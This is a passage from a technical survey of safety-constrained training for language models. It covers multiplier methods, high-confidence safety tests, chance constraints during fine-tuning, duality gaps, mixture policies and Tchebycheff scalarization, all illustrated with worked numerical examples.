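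Li and colleagues keep the adaptive multiplier but change its update rule. Their method, called optimistic, predicts the next step before taking it. In their experiments, they replace the multiplier's latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which damps the spiral. They prove that the last version of the policy, not only the average over training, approaches the solution at a steady exponential rate. That proof assumes the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. For a real network, they prove only that the last version ends up near the solution, within a distance that depends on errors in the training steps.

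In a problem with one request and two possible answers, their method reached the solution while ordinary updates kept oscillating. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways, with deliberately large steps that make ordinary updates unstable. The model trained with their method met the safety limit, while the one trained with ordinary updates became less safe. This answers, at least in theory, the claim that adaptive multipliers can't give guarantees for the released model. It doesn't show that ordinary updates fail at the smaller step sizes a careful developer would use.

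### Computing the multiplier before training

A developer can avoid the oscillation altogether by finding the multiplier first. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, start from the formula for $\pi_\lambda$. If the best policy is a known reweighting of the reference model, then answers from the reference model are enough to predict its average cost, without training anything. The right multiplier minimises a function with a single valley:

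$$D(\lambda) = \tau\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y))/\tau}\Big] + \lambda d$$

The slope of $D$ is the limit minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, so the bottom of the valley is where the two are equal. The method then takes three steps:

1. Sample answers from the reference model and score each for reward and cost.
2. Use these scores to find the multiplier for the chosen limit.
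3. Train the model once, with $r - \lambda C$ as its reward.

The scores from the first step can be reused for every limit. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and computed multipliers for eight limits. Each limit was a required improvement in the average safety score over the reference model, from −1.4 (slightly less safe) to 5.4. When they trained models with these multipliers, the measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their limits. As expected, larger multipliers gave safer but less helpful models. With GPT-4 Turbo comparing the answers, their curve showed a better tradeoff than every earlier method they tested.

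This is the most direct way to trace a curve with limits, because each point takes one ordinary training run. It assumes that training reaches the policy in the formula, though Li and colleagues point out that a real network may not be able to represent that policy. It also assumes that the sampled answers include the failures that matter. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer to a request once in 10,000 times, 128 samples will miss it about 99% of the time, and it won't be counted in the predicted cost.

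Chittepu and colleagues use the same calculation without retraining the model. They find the multiplier on a small set of prompts. For each request, the model then writes several answers and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda C$. Changing the limit requires only a new multiplier, so a developer could trace the curve with no training runs. However, each request takes several times as much computation to answer. In their tests, this method was the best of those that leave the model unchanged, and it came close to methods that fine-tune. The multiplier may be wrong if real requests differ from the prompts used to find it.

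### A limit that holds with a stated probability

All the methods so far estimate the average cost from samples, and a model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that a lucky model is unlikely to pass. The developer chooses a tolerance $\delta$, such as 10%, and sets aside some prompts that play no part in training. The finished model answers these $m$ prompts, and the developer calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

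$$\text{upper bound} = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-test, about 1.28 for $\delta$ = 10% and a large $m$. The procedure returns the model if the bound is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the model's measured average cost would have to be at least 0.10 below the limit to pass.

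To make passing the test more likely, training uses a pessimistic version of the constraint. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, and the multiple depends on the sizes of the training batch and the test set. A model that meets this stricter limit has some margin if its average cost happens to be higher on the test set.

The procedure has a probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit. It makes this error only when the calculated bound is below the limit and the true average cost is above it. The bound is then lower than the true cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ if the bound is valid. This guarantee covers one run of the procedure, so it no longer holds if a developer tests many candidates and releases whichever one passes.

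In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and a tolerance of 10%, the procedure never returned a model over the limit. If the trials are independent, that result supports a failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% tolerance. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show that the test catches bad models. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five limits from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

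The 90% confidence here applies to the average cost rather than to individual answers, so a model could pass with a small share of terrible answers. The t-test also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare and severe. Suppose nearly every answer scores −1, but one in 10,000 scores 20,000. The true average is about 1, above a limit of zero. A test of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of including no failures, in which case the model passes easily, even though the chance of wrongly passing it was supposed to be at most 10%. If the cost model never gives scores that large, the problem is instead that rare failures hardly affect the average.

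A developer who cares about rare failures could keep the procedure but replace the cost with the judge's yes-or-no verdict. The safety test would then be the zero-failure test described earlier, and checking a limit of one failure in a million would again require about three million judged answers.

### From average costs to individual prompts

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects to limits on average cost because even small violations may be serious. It restores the stricter requirement that every possible answer be safe, which *Safe RLHF* began with and then relaxed. In its formula, an unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never gives one. This works only if the reference model has at least some minimum probability of answering each request safely.

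Training towards this policy is simple. The data consists of pairs of answers in which people marked the more helpful one and labelled each as safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method reverses the preference. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. The model then trains on the preferences as usual. But language models give every possible answer a nonzero probability, so a real network can approach this policy but not reach it. The method also has no adjustable limit, so it aims only at the end of the curve where failures never happen. The developer still has to measure how close the model came.

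A chance constraint lies between an average and a ban. Entesari and Fazlyab, who proved that a limit on mean damage can hide severe damage on some prompts, use one to protect safety training during further fine-tuning. Their safety data consists of $n$ prompts, each with a known safe answer, and $\Delta_i$ is the damage on prompt $i$, which is again the fall in the log-probability of that answer. At most a share $\alpha$ of prompts may have damage above a threshold $t$ (which they write as $\tau$):

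$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > t\} \le \alpha$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training can't use this count directly. Changing the model slightly almost never moves a prompt across the threshold, so the count gives no direction for improvement. They therefore replace it with a ramp that is never below it:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - t),\; 0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

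Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\beta$ sets how steep the ramp is. Any prompt over the threshold adds more than 1 to the sum, so a model that meets this condition also meets the original one.

In their main experiments, $t = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10$. With these values $1 - \beta t$ is zero, and the ramp reduces to $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$$

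This limits average damage, counting improvements as zero so that they can't offset it. It guarantees the chance constraint through Markov's inequality, since an average of 0.005 allows at most 5% of prompts to exceed 0.1. It also keeps the average damage among the worst 5% of prompts to at most 0.1, which the chance constraint alone would not do. But every damaged prompt has the same influence on training, regardless of severity, so at these settings the method doesn't concentrate on the tail. It is also stricter than necessary. The earlier example, with damage of 0.6 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, would break this limit, although the chance constraint allows 5% of prompts to exceed 0.1.

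### Correcting each training step

Entesari and Fazlyab enforce the condition without a multiplier that carries over from step to step. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$, which lowers the task loss $L$ fastest. Their method uses the closest direction $v$ to this one that satisfies

$$\nabla g^\top v \le -\kappa\, g$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $g$ changes along $v$. If the model is exactly at the limit, $g$ is zero and may not rise. If the model has room to spare, $g$ may rise at a limited rate, and if the model is over the limit, $g$ must fall. The solution is a formula, so no search is necessary:

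$$v = -\nabla L - \lambda\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla g^\top \nabla L + \kappa\, g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and is exactly at the limit. The task alone would move them by (3, 1), and $\nabla g$ is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects safety. Then $\lambda$ is 3 and the corrected step is (0, 1). The method cancels the harmful part of the step and keeps the rest. If the task had moved the first parameter in the opposite direction, $\lambda$ would be zero and the step would be unchanged.

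They set $\kappa$ to one divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, each step may then use up all the room left before the limit, and must undo any violation completely. This would keep the model within the limit throughout training if $g$ were known exactly, but the method estimates $g$ and its gradient from batches of ten safety examples. About 60% of such batches would contain none of the worst 5% of prompts. The researchers suggest adding a safety margin to allow for this noise. The correction needs an extra pass through the model, which roughly doubles the time per step.

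### The poisoned-data tests

The tests simulate fine-tuning a model on harmful data, whether by accident or on purpose. The researchers first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. They then gave it 700 new harmful prompts and measured the share of answers to which a classifier assigned a harm probability above 0.4. They also measured accuracy on 200 questions from the ordinary task. The table adds more methods to the earlier comparison with SafeLoRA on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Qwen-3.5-4B. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three random seeds.

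| Method | How it protects safety | Accuracy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before poisoned fine-tuning | – | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | no protection | 63.3% ± 6.4 | 63.7% ± 4.7 |
| SafeGrad | removes conflicts between task and safety gradients | 54.2% ± 8.3 | 49.5% ± 2.6 |
| Lisa | alternates task and safety training | 29.0% ± 4.1 | 53.2% ± 3.2 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | chance constraint | 26.7% ± 11.0 | 36.0% ± 5.2 |
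| AsFT | penalises changes that stray from the safety direction | 13.8% ± 1.6 | 34.8% ± 0.6 |
| SafeLoRA | adjusts the model after fine-tuning | 13.5% ± 0.5 | 35.8% ± 1.2 |

On these averages, SafeGrad dominates Lisa, and AsFT dominates SafeLoRA. The other methods are on the table's frontier. The chance constraint held the harm rate near its starting level and ended with about twice the accuracy of AsFT and SafeLoRA. SafeGrad was twice as accurate as the chance constraint, but its harm rate was 13.5 points higher. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is between methods that keep harm at its starting level, and theirs is the most accurate of those. That comparison is reasonable for a developer with exactly this limit, but it doesn't make their method better than SafeGrad for a developer who could accept more harm.

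Some of the claimed gains are also within the noise. The 12.9-point lead over AsFT is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three seeds. On the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, they report that their method beat plain fine-tuning on accuracy, but the scores were 32.5% ± 8.7 and 30.0% ± 8.0. On the sentiment task SST-2, their harm rate of 34.0% ± 3.2 is hard to distinguish from SafeLoRA's 36.3% ± 1.4. The evidence is stronger when only 5% of the GSM8K data was harmful. Their method then reached 39.5% ± 0.5 accuracy against SafeLoRA's 14.7% ± 2.3, though with slightly more harm (38.6% against 35.4%). SafeGrad reached 62.3% ± 7.8 accuracy at a harm rate of 41.5% ± 2.6, a tradeoff many developers would prefer.

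None of these failures is rare. A harm rate of 36% means that the classifier flagged answers to more than one in three harmful prompts, and for Llama-3.1-8B the rate was 79%. The 5% in the constraint refers to the share of safety prompts whose known safe answer becomes noticeably less likely, not to the harm rate. A model that was unsafe before fine-tuning can therefore meet the constraint perfectly and remain just as unsafe. The same data also couldn't support a much stricter rule, because with 5,000 safety prompts the smallest share above zero is 1 in 5,000.

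Adjusting the constraint also barely changes the harm rate. On SST-2, the researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and got harm rates of 31.3%, 32.0%, 30.0% and 31.4%, with no consistent trend. Varying $t$ from 0 to 0.2 gave harm rates between 31.1% and 35.0%. They present this as robustness, which is useful to someone who wants one safe model but a drawback for tracing a curve, since all these settings gave nearly the same point. Even the loosest value of $\alpha$ allows average damage of only 0.02, a fall of about 2% in the probability of a safe answer, so a developer would have to try much looser limits to get results near SafeGrad's.

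They also tried an adaptive multiplier on the same problem. Its accuracy was within 2 points of their main method's on all three tasks, but it produced more harm on two of them. It doesn't need the separate pass through the model, so it runs about as fast as training with an ordinary penalty.

### Limits or weights

A limit is easier to explain to an outsider than a weight. A regulator or a customer can understand "at most one serious failure in 100,000 requests" and argue that it is too high. They would struggle to make sense of a weight of 87,000 points per unit of failure probability, which also changes if the developer rescales the usefulness score from 0–100 to 0–10. This advantage disappears when the limit applies to a learned harm score. A limit such as "average cost below −4" is no more meaningful to an outsider than a weight, and it depends on the cost model that assigns the scores.

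Weights are easier to optimise than limits. With a weight, the training objective stays fixed, no multiplier can oscillate, and there is always some best policy. A limit may be impossible to meet, in which case an adaptive multiplier keeps rising. The one-shot method removes much of this difference by converting the limit into a weight before training. Neither approach solves the problem of rare failures, because both need a continuous harm score to train on. A developer who wants a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 will usually have to set a limit on the harm score, measure real failures, and adjust the limit.

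A limit is much easier to audit than a weight, provided the limit concerns the model's answers. An auditor can sample answers from the released model and check the failure probability without knowing how the developer trained it. Confirming that the developer used a certain weight would require access to the training run, and the failure probability would still be unknown. The limit in the chance-constrained method is harder to check than a failure rate because the auditor would need the probabilities that both the old and new models assign to particular texts.

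The multiplier gives the slope of the curve at the operating point, which is how much usefulness the model lost for the last small gain in safety. Readers can't work this out from the limit alone, so a developer could publish the multiplier along with the limit and the measured failure probability. However, the final multiplier from an adaptive run may be far from the right value if training was still oscillating, and it measures usefulness lost per unit of harm score. Training a second model at a slightly different limit, and dividing the change in usefulness by the change in measured failures, would give the slope in units that people can use, as long as both changes are larger than the measurement error.

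## When the frontier is not convex

A constraint can find models that a weighted sum misses. None of the three invented models below dominates another. The last three columns give their weighted totals, $U - \lambda p$, with the highest in bold.

| Model | Usefulness | Failure probability | Total at λ = 4,000 | At λ = 15,000 | At λ = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.000001 | 60.0 | 60.0 | **60.0** |
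| M | 61 | 0.0002 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| B | 80 | 0.001 | **76.0** | **65.0** | 55.0 |

M is 1 point more useful than A and fails 0.000199 more often, so it beats A only if $\lambda$ is below about 5,000. M is 19 points less useful than B and fails 0.0008 less often, so it beats B only if $\lambda$ is above 23,750. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a sweep would give B for every weight up to about 20,000 and A above that.

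A supported point is a frontier point that has the best weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. A and B are supported, but M is not, because it lies below the straight line from A to B on a chart with failure probability on the horizontal axis and usefulness on the vertical axis. A frontier that dips below a line between two of its points is not convex, and no choice of weights makes a point in the dip best.

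A limit of 0.0002 on the failure probability does select M. It rules out B, and M is more useful than A. But no multiplier $\lambda$ turns this constrained problem into a weighted sum with the same answer. The size of the mismatch is called the duality gap:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big[\,U(\pi) - \lambda\,(p(\pi) - d)\,\big] \;-\; V(d)$$

A method that searches for the best multiplier works with the first term, the dual value. This value is never lower than $V(d)$, the best usefulness within the limit. Here it is 63.98, at a multiplier of about 20,020, which is 2.98 points above the $V(d)$ of 61.

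Suppose a developer adjusted the multiplier during training, and training could move freely among these three models. Whenever the multiplier was below 20,020, the best model would be B, which breaks the limit, so the multiplier would rise. Above 20,020, the best model would be A, which is well within the limit, so the multiplier would fall. Training would alternate between A and B, with B in about 20% of the steps, and would never reach M.

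### A coin toss that beats M

Those proportions suggest a better option than M. A mixture policy picks at random, with fixed odds, which of several models answers. If it sends a share $w$ of requests to B and the rest to A, then

$$U = (1-w)\,60 + w\,80, \qquad p = (1-w)\,0.000001 + w\,0.001$$

When $w$ is about 20%, the mixture has the same failure probability as M, 0.0002, and a usefulness of about 64. This is 3 points higher than M's usefulness, and the difference equals the duality gap. Sending 5% of requests to B instead matches M's usefulness of 61 with about a quarter of its failures. M was on the frontier only because the options considered did not include mixtures.

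The general argument has four steps:

1. Average usefulness and failure probability are both averages over requests and answers.
2. A mixture's averages are therefore the weighted averages of its models' results, so its pair lies on the straight line between theirs.
3. The developer may release any policy, including a mixture.
4. The frontier therefore can't dip below a line between two of its points, and every frontier point is best for some weight.

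Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a general version for agents that act over many steps. They take the best policies at two different limits and show that some policy achieves the average of their results. $V(d)$ at the limit halfway between is therefore at least the average of its values at those two limits. A curve with this property has a suitable multiplier at every point. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). Under these conditions, weights and constraints trace the same frontier.

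*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the shape more exactly for problems with finitely many situations and actions. If policies may be random, the attainable results form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, so varying the weights over all positive values finds every frontier policy and no other policies. If policies must be deterministic, weights can miss some of the frontier, as they miss M.

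Huang and colleagues state the corresponding result for language models trained with a KL penalty, where usefulness means reward minus the penalty. There is no duality gap if some policy meets every safety limit by some margin. Their one-shot method relies on this result.

Even when the theorems hold, models can tie. At $\lambda$ = 20,020, A, B and every mixture of them have the same weighted total, so the developer can't determine from the weight alone that 20% of requests should go to B. Qiu and colleagues consider this a practical weakness of weights, because one weight can correspond to a whole flat stretch of the frontier. The KL penalty removes such ties, because a mixture's divergence is no larger than the average of its models' divergences and usually smaller. Huang and colleagues prove that with one constraint the solution is unique, unless the safety score depends only on the prompt.

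### If the developer releases only one model

A developer may not want to run two models, or may have only three saved checkpoints to choose from. The choice is then among three fixed pairs, M is on the frontier, and the developer can find it only by setting a constraint.

However, there are ways around this restriction. The mixture's answer probabilities are $(1-w)\,\pi_A(y|x) + w\,\pi_B(y|x)$, which is itself a policy, so in principle a single network could produce them. A developer could also choose between the models without randomness, by computing a fixed code from the text of each request and sending requests with a fifth of the codes to B. If there are many different requests and none is very common, the averages would be almost the same as with random choice. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the deterministic problem with a single situation and a handful of actions, which can't be divided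 this way.

Blending the two networks' parameters is no substitute, because the result may lie below the line between the originals.

### Who gets the riskier model

Over a million requests, M and the 20% mixture would each produce about 200 serious failures. In the mixture, B would cause about 199 of them. Whether that concentration is acceptable depends on how the developer assigns requests and on who suffers when the model fails.

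If each account is assigned permanently to one model, a fifth of users get B. Someone who sends 1,000 requests to B has a 63% chance of at least one serious failure, compared with 0.1% for someone who sends them to A. If the failure is bad medical advice, the users bear the harm themselves, and those assigned to B can reasonably object that a lottery put them at a thousand times the risk on each request. B is also much more useful, so some users would choose it if asked, and letting them choose is easier to defend than assigning them at random.

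If the developer chooses between A and B at random for each request, every user has about an 18% chance of a failure in 1,000 requests, the same as with M. But choosing again for each request helps anyone who is trying to cause a failure. If A always refuses a dangerous request and B always complies, asking ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one harmful answer. M might also comply when asked repeatedly, but its failure probability alone isn't enough to tell whether it would.

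The argument about unlucky users is weaker when the victims are third parties, as when a model gives someone instructions for a weapon. These victims didn't choose a model, and they care about the total number of failures, not which model failed. That total is the same under M and the mixture.

In practice, a developer with both models would do better than a coin toss by using a classifier that sends A the requests that look dangerous and B the rest. If the classifier is reasonably accurate, this gives a pair above the straight line, so the line is only a lower bound on the best that the two models can achieve together.

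### If the network can't represent every policy

The theorems allow any assignment of probabilities to answers, but a real network has a limited number of parameters. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose the network can match any policy's answer probabilities on every request, with the differences adding up to at most $\varepsilon$. When each request gets one answer, the dual value computed for the network is at most this far below the best usefulness that unrestricted policies can achieve within the limit:

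$$(B_U + \lambda^* B_h)\,\varepsilon$$

$B_U$ and $B_h$ are the largest possible usefulness score and harm verdict, and $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at a slightly stricter limit. Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network.

For rare failures the loss could be large, because the multiplier is large. With usefulness up to 100, verdicts of 0 or 1 and a multiplier of about 20,000, the bound on the loss is roughly $20{,}100\,\varepsilon$. To guarantee a loss below 1 point, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00005 or less. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0002 or more, the stricter limit is impossible to meet and the theorem gives no guarantee. It would be very hard to confirm that a language model can match every policy this closely. The bound is a worst case, so the real loss may be much smaller.

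Their experiment shows the effect on a small scale. A simulated agent could reach a goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, but it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the researchers made groups of neighbouring squares share one rule, the duality gap grew. With the coarsest grouping, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy at all.

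Lu and colleagues give a related reason to distrust fixed weights for language models. They point out that a network's scores are a highly non-convex function of its parameters, but this doesn't determine the shape of the frontier. The scores are also non-convex in the parameters in the problems that Paternain and colleagues study, and the frontier there is still convex if the network is flexible enough. Non-convexity in the parameters mainly makes it hard for training to find the best model for a given weight.

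### If the safety measure is not an average

This is the most serious objection for rare failures, because on several tail measures a mixture of two models doesn't score the weighted average of their values. Suppose one model's answers have a harm score of 10 in 2% of cases and 0 otherwise, while another model's answers always score 0. Their CVaRs at the 1% level are 10 and 0. An equal mixture scores 10 in 1% of its answers, so its worst 1% consists entirely of 10s and its CVaR is 10, not the average of 5.

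The reason is visible in the threshold formula for CVaR, which takes this form for costs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

For any fixed threshold $\eta$, the expression in braces contains an ordinary average, so it changes linearly with the mixture weights. The minimum of many linear functions can lie above the straight line joining its two ends, but never below it. A mixture's CVaR is therefore at least the weighted average of its models' CVaRs, and often higher.

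This can produce a dip in the frontier that no mixture of models removes. For example, the safe model could have a usefulness of 60 and the risky one 80, while a third model has a usefulness of 66 and causes a harm of 10 in 0.5% of its answers.

| Model | Usefulness | Failure probability | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 66 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Risky | 80 | 0.02 | 10 |
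| 25% risky, 75% safe | 65 | 0.005 | 5 |

The middle model beats the mixture with the same CVaR, so it belongs on the frontier even when mixtures are allowed. But the three models' frontier is not convex when failures are measured by CVaR, and no weight on CVaR selects the middle model. The weight would have to be below 1.2 for it to beat the safe model and above 2.8 for it to beat the risky one. If the developer uses failure probability instead, the frontier is convex, and any weight between about 930 and 1,200 selects the middle model.

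Some tail measures don't have this problem. A chance constraint on answers limits the share of answers above a given level of harm. That share is an average of yes-or-no results, so it changes linearly with the mixing weights. Mixing tends to lower the highest query risk over a fixed list of requests, even though that measure is not an average. If A always fails on one request, B always fails on a different one, and neither fails on any other, an equal mixture has a highest query risk of 0.5 instead of 1.

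Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, judge an agent's reward and safety under the least favourable version of its environment, which is another measure that isn't a plain average. They prove that the duality gap can be positive under this measure, though they mention earlier work that found no gap with a different set of policies. Their counterexample uses policies that make a fresh random choice at every step. If a single coin toss at the start picked one of two policies for the whole run, the mixture's worst case would be at least as good as the average of the two policies' worst cases, and the gap would close. For a chatbot judged on whole conversations, it could therefore matter whether the developer picks a model at random once per conversation or once per message.

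### Dips that come from the axis

Charts of rare failures usually have a logarithmic risk axis, because a linear one would squeeze all failure rates below 1 in 10,000 into a sliver at the edge. But mixtures lie on a straight line only when the axis is linear.

| Share of requests sent to B | Usefulness | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 60.02 | 1 in 500,000 |
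| 1% | 60.2 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 62 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 70 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 80 | 1 in 1,000 |

Sending one request in a thousand to B doubles the failure probability and adds almost no usefulness. On a logarithmic failure axis, the usefulness of the mixtures stays nearly level for most of the chart and then climbs steeply at the risky end. The mixing line therefore appears to dip far below a straight line from A to B. Halfway across, at a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000, the mixture has a usefulness of 60.6, while the straight line is at 70.

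A dip on such a chart is weak evidence that a weighted sum will miss a model. Suppose a model has a usefulness of 70 and a failure probability of 0.0002. On a logarithmic axis, it lies below the ruler line, which is at about 75 for that probability. On an ordinary axis, it lies well above the mixing line, which is at 64, and any weight between 12,500 and about 50,000 selects it. A developer who used the logarithm of $p$ in the weighted sum instead of $p$ would miss this model at every weight.

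If every tenfold cut in failures lowers average helpfulness by the same number of points, the frontier is straight when the failure rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis it bulges upwards, so every point is supported.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

If a frontier really does dip, the developer can use a constraint or replace the weighted sum with a formula that can reach into the dip. The best-known is Tchebycheff scalarization. It sets an ideal value for each measure, $U^*$ and $p^*$, which no model beats, and minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

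$$T(\pi) = \max\big\{\, w_U\,(U^* - U(\pi)),\;\; w_p\,(p(\pi) - p^*) \,\big\}$$

With $U^*$ = 80, $p^*$ = 0, $w_U$ = 1 and $w_p$ = 50,000 in the first example, the weighted shortfalls in usefulness and safety are 20 and 0.05 for A, 19 and 10 for M, and 0 and 50 for B. Only the larger shortfall counts for each model, so M wins with 19, against 20 for A and 50 for B. M wins for any $w_p$ between 19,000 and 100,000. A weighted sum would instead let A's near-perfect safety make up for its poor usefulness.

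Qiu and colleagues show that positive weights can find every frontier policy but can also return a policy that ties with a better one. For example, a model with the same usefulness as M, 61, and a failure probability of 0.0003 would have shortfalls of 19 and 15, so it would tie with M even though M dominates it. If the minimum is unique, the policy is on the frontier.

The Tchebycheff formula is also useful on a convex frontier. Each weight selects a particular mixture of A and B, which a weighted sum can't do. For example, a $w_p$ of about 80,000 selects the 20% mixture.

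The maximum causes trouble in training. It has a corner where the two shortfalls are equal, and there the gradient is undefined. On either side of the corner, training improves one measure and ignores the other. Chen and colleagues note that the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) introduced a version that rounds off the corner:

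$$T_\mu(\pi) = \mu \ln\Big( e^{\,w_U (U^* - U(\pi))/\mu} + e^{\,w_p (p(\pi) - p^*)/\mu} \Big)$$

The smooth version approaches the original maximum as the smoothing parameter $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, and behaves more like a weighted sum as $\mu$ grows. With the weights above, the best point is M at $\mu = 1$ but A at $\mu = 10$, so too much smoothing misses the points the method was meant to find. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) includes a proof that, for the problems it covers, the smooth version can reach every frontier point with suitable positive weights.

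### Results in training

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared the two formulas on small simulated tasks. In one, a submarine looks for treasure, and more valuable treasure takes longer to reach. The paper used a version with ten frontier points, arranged so that a weighted sum can select only the two extremes. With eleven sets of weights, the weighted sum found those two points and the Tchebycheff formula found three. An algorithm that learns many policies at once, without weights, found nine.

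Their hypervolume scores barely reflect the difference. Hypervolume is the area that the found points dominate, measured from a fixed bad reference point. The two extremes alone score 777.7, and the complete frontier scores 801.8. A developer who reported only hypervolume could miss four fifths of the frontier and still get 97% of the complete frontier's score.

The submarine's owner also probably wouldn't want the missing points. One has a treasure value of 13.71 and a time penalty of 8.33. Choosing randomly between the two extremes, with the odds set to give the same average treasure, gives an average time penalty of about 6.5. The missing points are worth having only if the owner cares about each trip rather than the average over many trips.

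In the other task, an agent collects three kinds of objects from four rooms, and the true frontier is unknown. The weighted sum did much better there, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49 for the Tchebycheff formula, so a formula that can in theory reach every point on the frontier may still reach fewer of them in practice.

Results on larger problems are also mixed. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed Tchebycheff formulas often make training unstable. Their method for robots increases the smoothing when the objectives conflict and reduces it when they agree. In tests, robots trained with it learned policies in dips in the frontier that weighted sums can't reach. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, used the smooth Tchebycheff formula to train agents to divide a city's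 resources. They consider it more robust than a weighted sum when the frontier dips, but it still struggled when the frontier also had breaks.

The way a method is trained can leave parts of the frontier unexplored, even when a weighted sum could reach them. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum and changed only how training uses it. Standard methods add the objectives together early, so opposing signals cancel, which removed up to 65% of the learning signal in the paper's measurements. The new method processes each objective separately, applies the weights last, and adds a term that pushes the policy to behave differently under different weights. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, its hypervolume was about 2.5 times that of the best earlier method. The earlier methods had missed large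 parts of the frontier for reasons other than non-convexity.

### Has anyone measured a dip in a language model's frontier?

Papers on language models often warn that weighted sums miss part of the frontier. Lu and colleagues state this as a proven limitation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) repeats the textbook caveat and lists constraints among the remedies. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that non-convex frontiers "may arise" when developers train for several goals. These geometric arguments establish what would happen if the frontier dipped, but they include no measured frontier that does.

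Gu and colleagues also illustrate the problem using scores of individual answers in a training set. The best answers to a request may well form a curve that dips in the middle, for example if one answer is very helpful, another is very safe, and the compromise between them is poor at both. But a model's helpfulness and safety scores are averages over its answers, and it can give the helpful answer some of the time and the safe one otherwise, so a dip among answers doesn't imply a dip among models. Their method did better than five others, but it also selects different training data and trains in two stages, so we can't infer the frontier's shape from its success.

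Measured frontiers often have too few points to show a dip, which takes at least three undominated points. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports results for agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. On one security benchmark, its search found two undominated harnesses in early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both measures.

The comparison of fine-tuning methods by Entesari and Fazlyab, described in the section on constraints, has five points on its frontier. In order of rising harm rate on the school maths task, they are AsFT, the model before fine-tuning, the chance constraint, SafeGrad and plain fine-tuning. Along this list, the accuracy gained per extra percentage point of harm falls from 16 points to 9.7, 2.0 and then 0.6. All five points are therefore supported, and the measured frontier is convex. This is weak evidence of convexity because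 the two steepest slopes depend on differences in harm of 1 percentage point or less, which are within the noise. The points also come from different methods.

A convincing measurement of a dip would need a model that lies below the mixing line, on an ordinary axis, by more than the measurement error. The cause might still be a poor training run rather than a limit of the network, which the developer could check by retraining at that setting. Retraining may not be worthwhile if usefulness and failure probability are the measures that matter and mixing is acceptable, because mixing the two models at the ends of the line already gives a better result.

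## How noise distorts an estimated frontier

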